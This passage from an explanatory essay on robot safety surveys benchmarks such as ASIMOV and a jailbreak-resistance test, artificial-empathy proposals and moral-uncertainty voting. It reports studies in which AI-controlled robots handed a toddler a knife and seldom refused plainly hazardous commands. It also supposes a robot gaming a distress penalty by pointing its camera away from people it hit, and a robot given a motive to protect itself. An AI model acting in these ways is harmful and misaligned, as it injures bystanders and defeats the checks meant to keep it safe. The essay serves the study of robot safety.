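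The models did best at describing a danger and worse at judging what to do about it. An error of 0.75 seconds is also large for a moving machine, since a delivery robot at 2 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. In the last test, the model gets instructions such as a 10-kilogram limit for each arm and has to judge weights from a picture. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning time helped, and that models trained on worked examples of safe reasoning beat all the others they had tested.

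Those models are now more than a year old. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following safety limits and detecting people nearby. She also introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's motors and asks for human help when it is unsure. In November 2026 the company added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can trick a robot into ignoring its safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company reported 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon. A high score means the model keeps to its rules when people try to trick it, which is valuable only if the rules are good and the model recognises when they apply.

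A rule against giving knives to toddlers doesn't protect anyone if the model doesn't realise that it is holding a knife or that the person in front of it is a toddler. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always harmless in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be different.

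Misunderstanding doesn't explain every failure. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a test called RoboHarm, in which researchers told three AI systems to carry out five plainly hazardous tasks with real robot arms. The instructions described the danger, so the systems didn't have to spot it through a camera. In 300 trials, the researchers recorded 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. That count leaves out any system that declined by keeping still, and a system that didn't refuse didn't necessarily complete the task.

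### Artificial empathy

Most people don't need a definition of harm to avoid running others over, partly because they find other people's pain unpleasant. Some researchers want to build something similar into machines. In 2019 Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman proposed an agent that uses its own learned values to estimate how good it would be to be in another's position, and adds that estimate to its score. Nobody has to write a list of harms, because the agent applies its own preferences to others, as the golden rule recommends.

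The weakness is that a robot's preferences differ from a person's. The delivery robot loses points only for delay. If it puts itself in the place of a pedestrian who would lie on the pavement for 20 minutes, it counts 1,200 lost points and goes round. If the pedestrian would be up again in five seconds with a broken wrist, it counts only 5 lost points, because it has no wrists and its own values don't cover breaking one. With equal weight on both parties, driving through then scores 48 − 5 = 43, which beats the 40 for going round.

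A negative reward for other people's distress, the alternative mentioned earlier, would penalise the robot for hitting a pedestrian who cries out, but not one who is knocked unconscious. It would also penalise the robot for passing a child who is crying over a dropped ice cream. As with the bumper switch, the robot could learn to avoid the signal rather than the injury, for example by pointing its camera away from the people it has hit.

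Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in 2023 that machines which can read feelings but are unaffected by them would resemble sociopaths. They proposed giving robots a kind of vulnerability, so that a robot has to maintain its own body and learns to respond to threats to other bodies as it does to threats to its own. This might help prevent injuries like the broken wrist, since the robot could be damaged too. But it would also give the robot a motive to protect itself, which could conflict with protecting the pedestrian. Designers would also not want to copy every feature of human empathy, which is usually stronger for people who are nearby or familiar, because a delivery robot should be equally careful with strangers.

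### When people disagree

All these methods take their standard from people, and people disagree. ASIMOV partly avoids this problem. For the text scenarios, five people answered each question, and Jindal and colleagues dropped the questions on which the answers differed too much. They kept an image only if at least 80% of raters agreed that it contained an object the robot should leave alone. This makes the scores more reliable but leaves few cases in the test on which reasonable people differ. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend any single constitution, because laws and customs vary. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person is around, while a hospital needs robots that can work close to people.

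Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman studied this problem for learning agents in 2021. Their agent divides its confidence among several moral theories, each of which scores its actions. The theories have no common scale and no rule for converting between their scores, so the obvious method of adding the scores, weighted by confidence, is unreliable. Suppose a robot carrying a defibrillator can reach a dying man in time only by knocking over a bystander. The robot has 60% confidence in a theory about outcomes, which scores this at +10, and 40% in a theory about duties, which scores it at −1. The total is 6 − 0.4 = 5.6, so the robot knocks the bystander over. If the second theory's author had scored the same breach at −100, the total would be −34 and the robot would wait.

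Ecoffet and Lehman therefore let the theories vote, with influence in proportion to the robot's confidence in each. They found that, in simple versions of the trolley problem, this could restrain the extreme behaviour that comes from following one theory alone. But if each theory casts all its votes every time, a theory with 60% of the robot's confidence wins every two-way choice, even when the choice barely matters under that theory. A designer can let theories save their votes for the choices that matter most to them, but then has to decide how they may bargain. Herlau notes that the designer must also decide what the theories contain and how much confidence each deserves.

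Hardly any moral theory permits running over a pedestrian to save eight seconds, so a robot following almost any mixture of them would go around the pedestrian. The theories start to disagree over how much risk a passing robot may impose on someone who hasn't agreed to it, and whether it should abandon a delivery to help a stranger on the ice.
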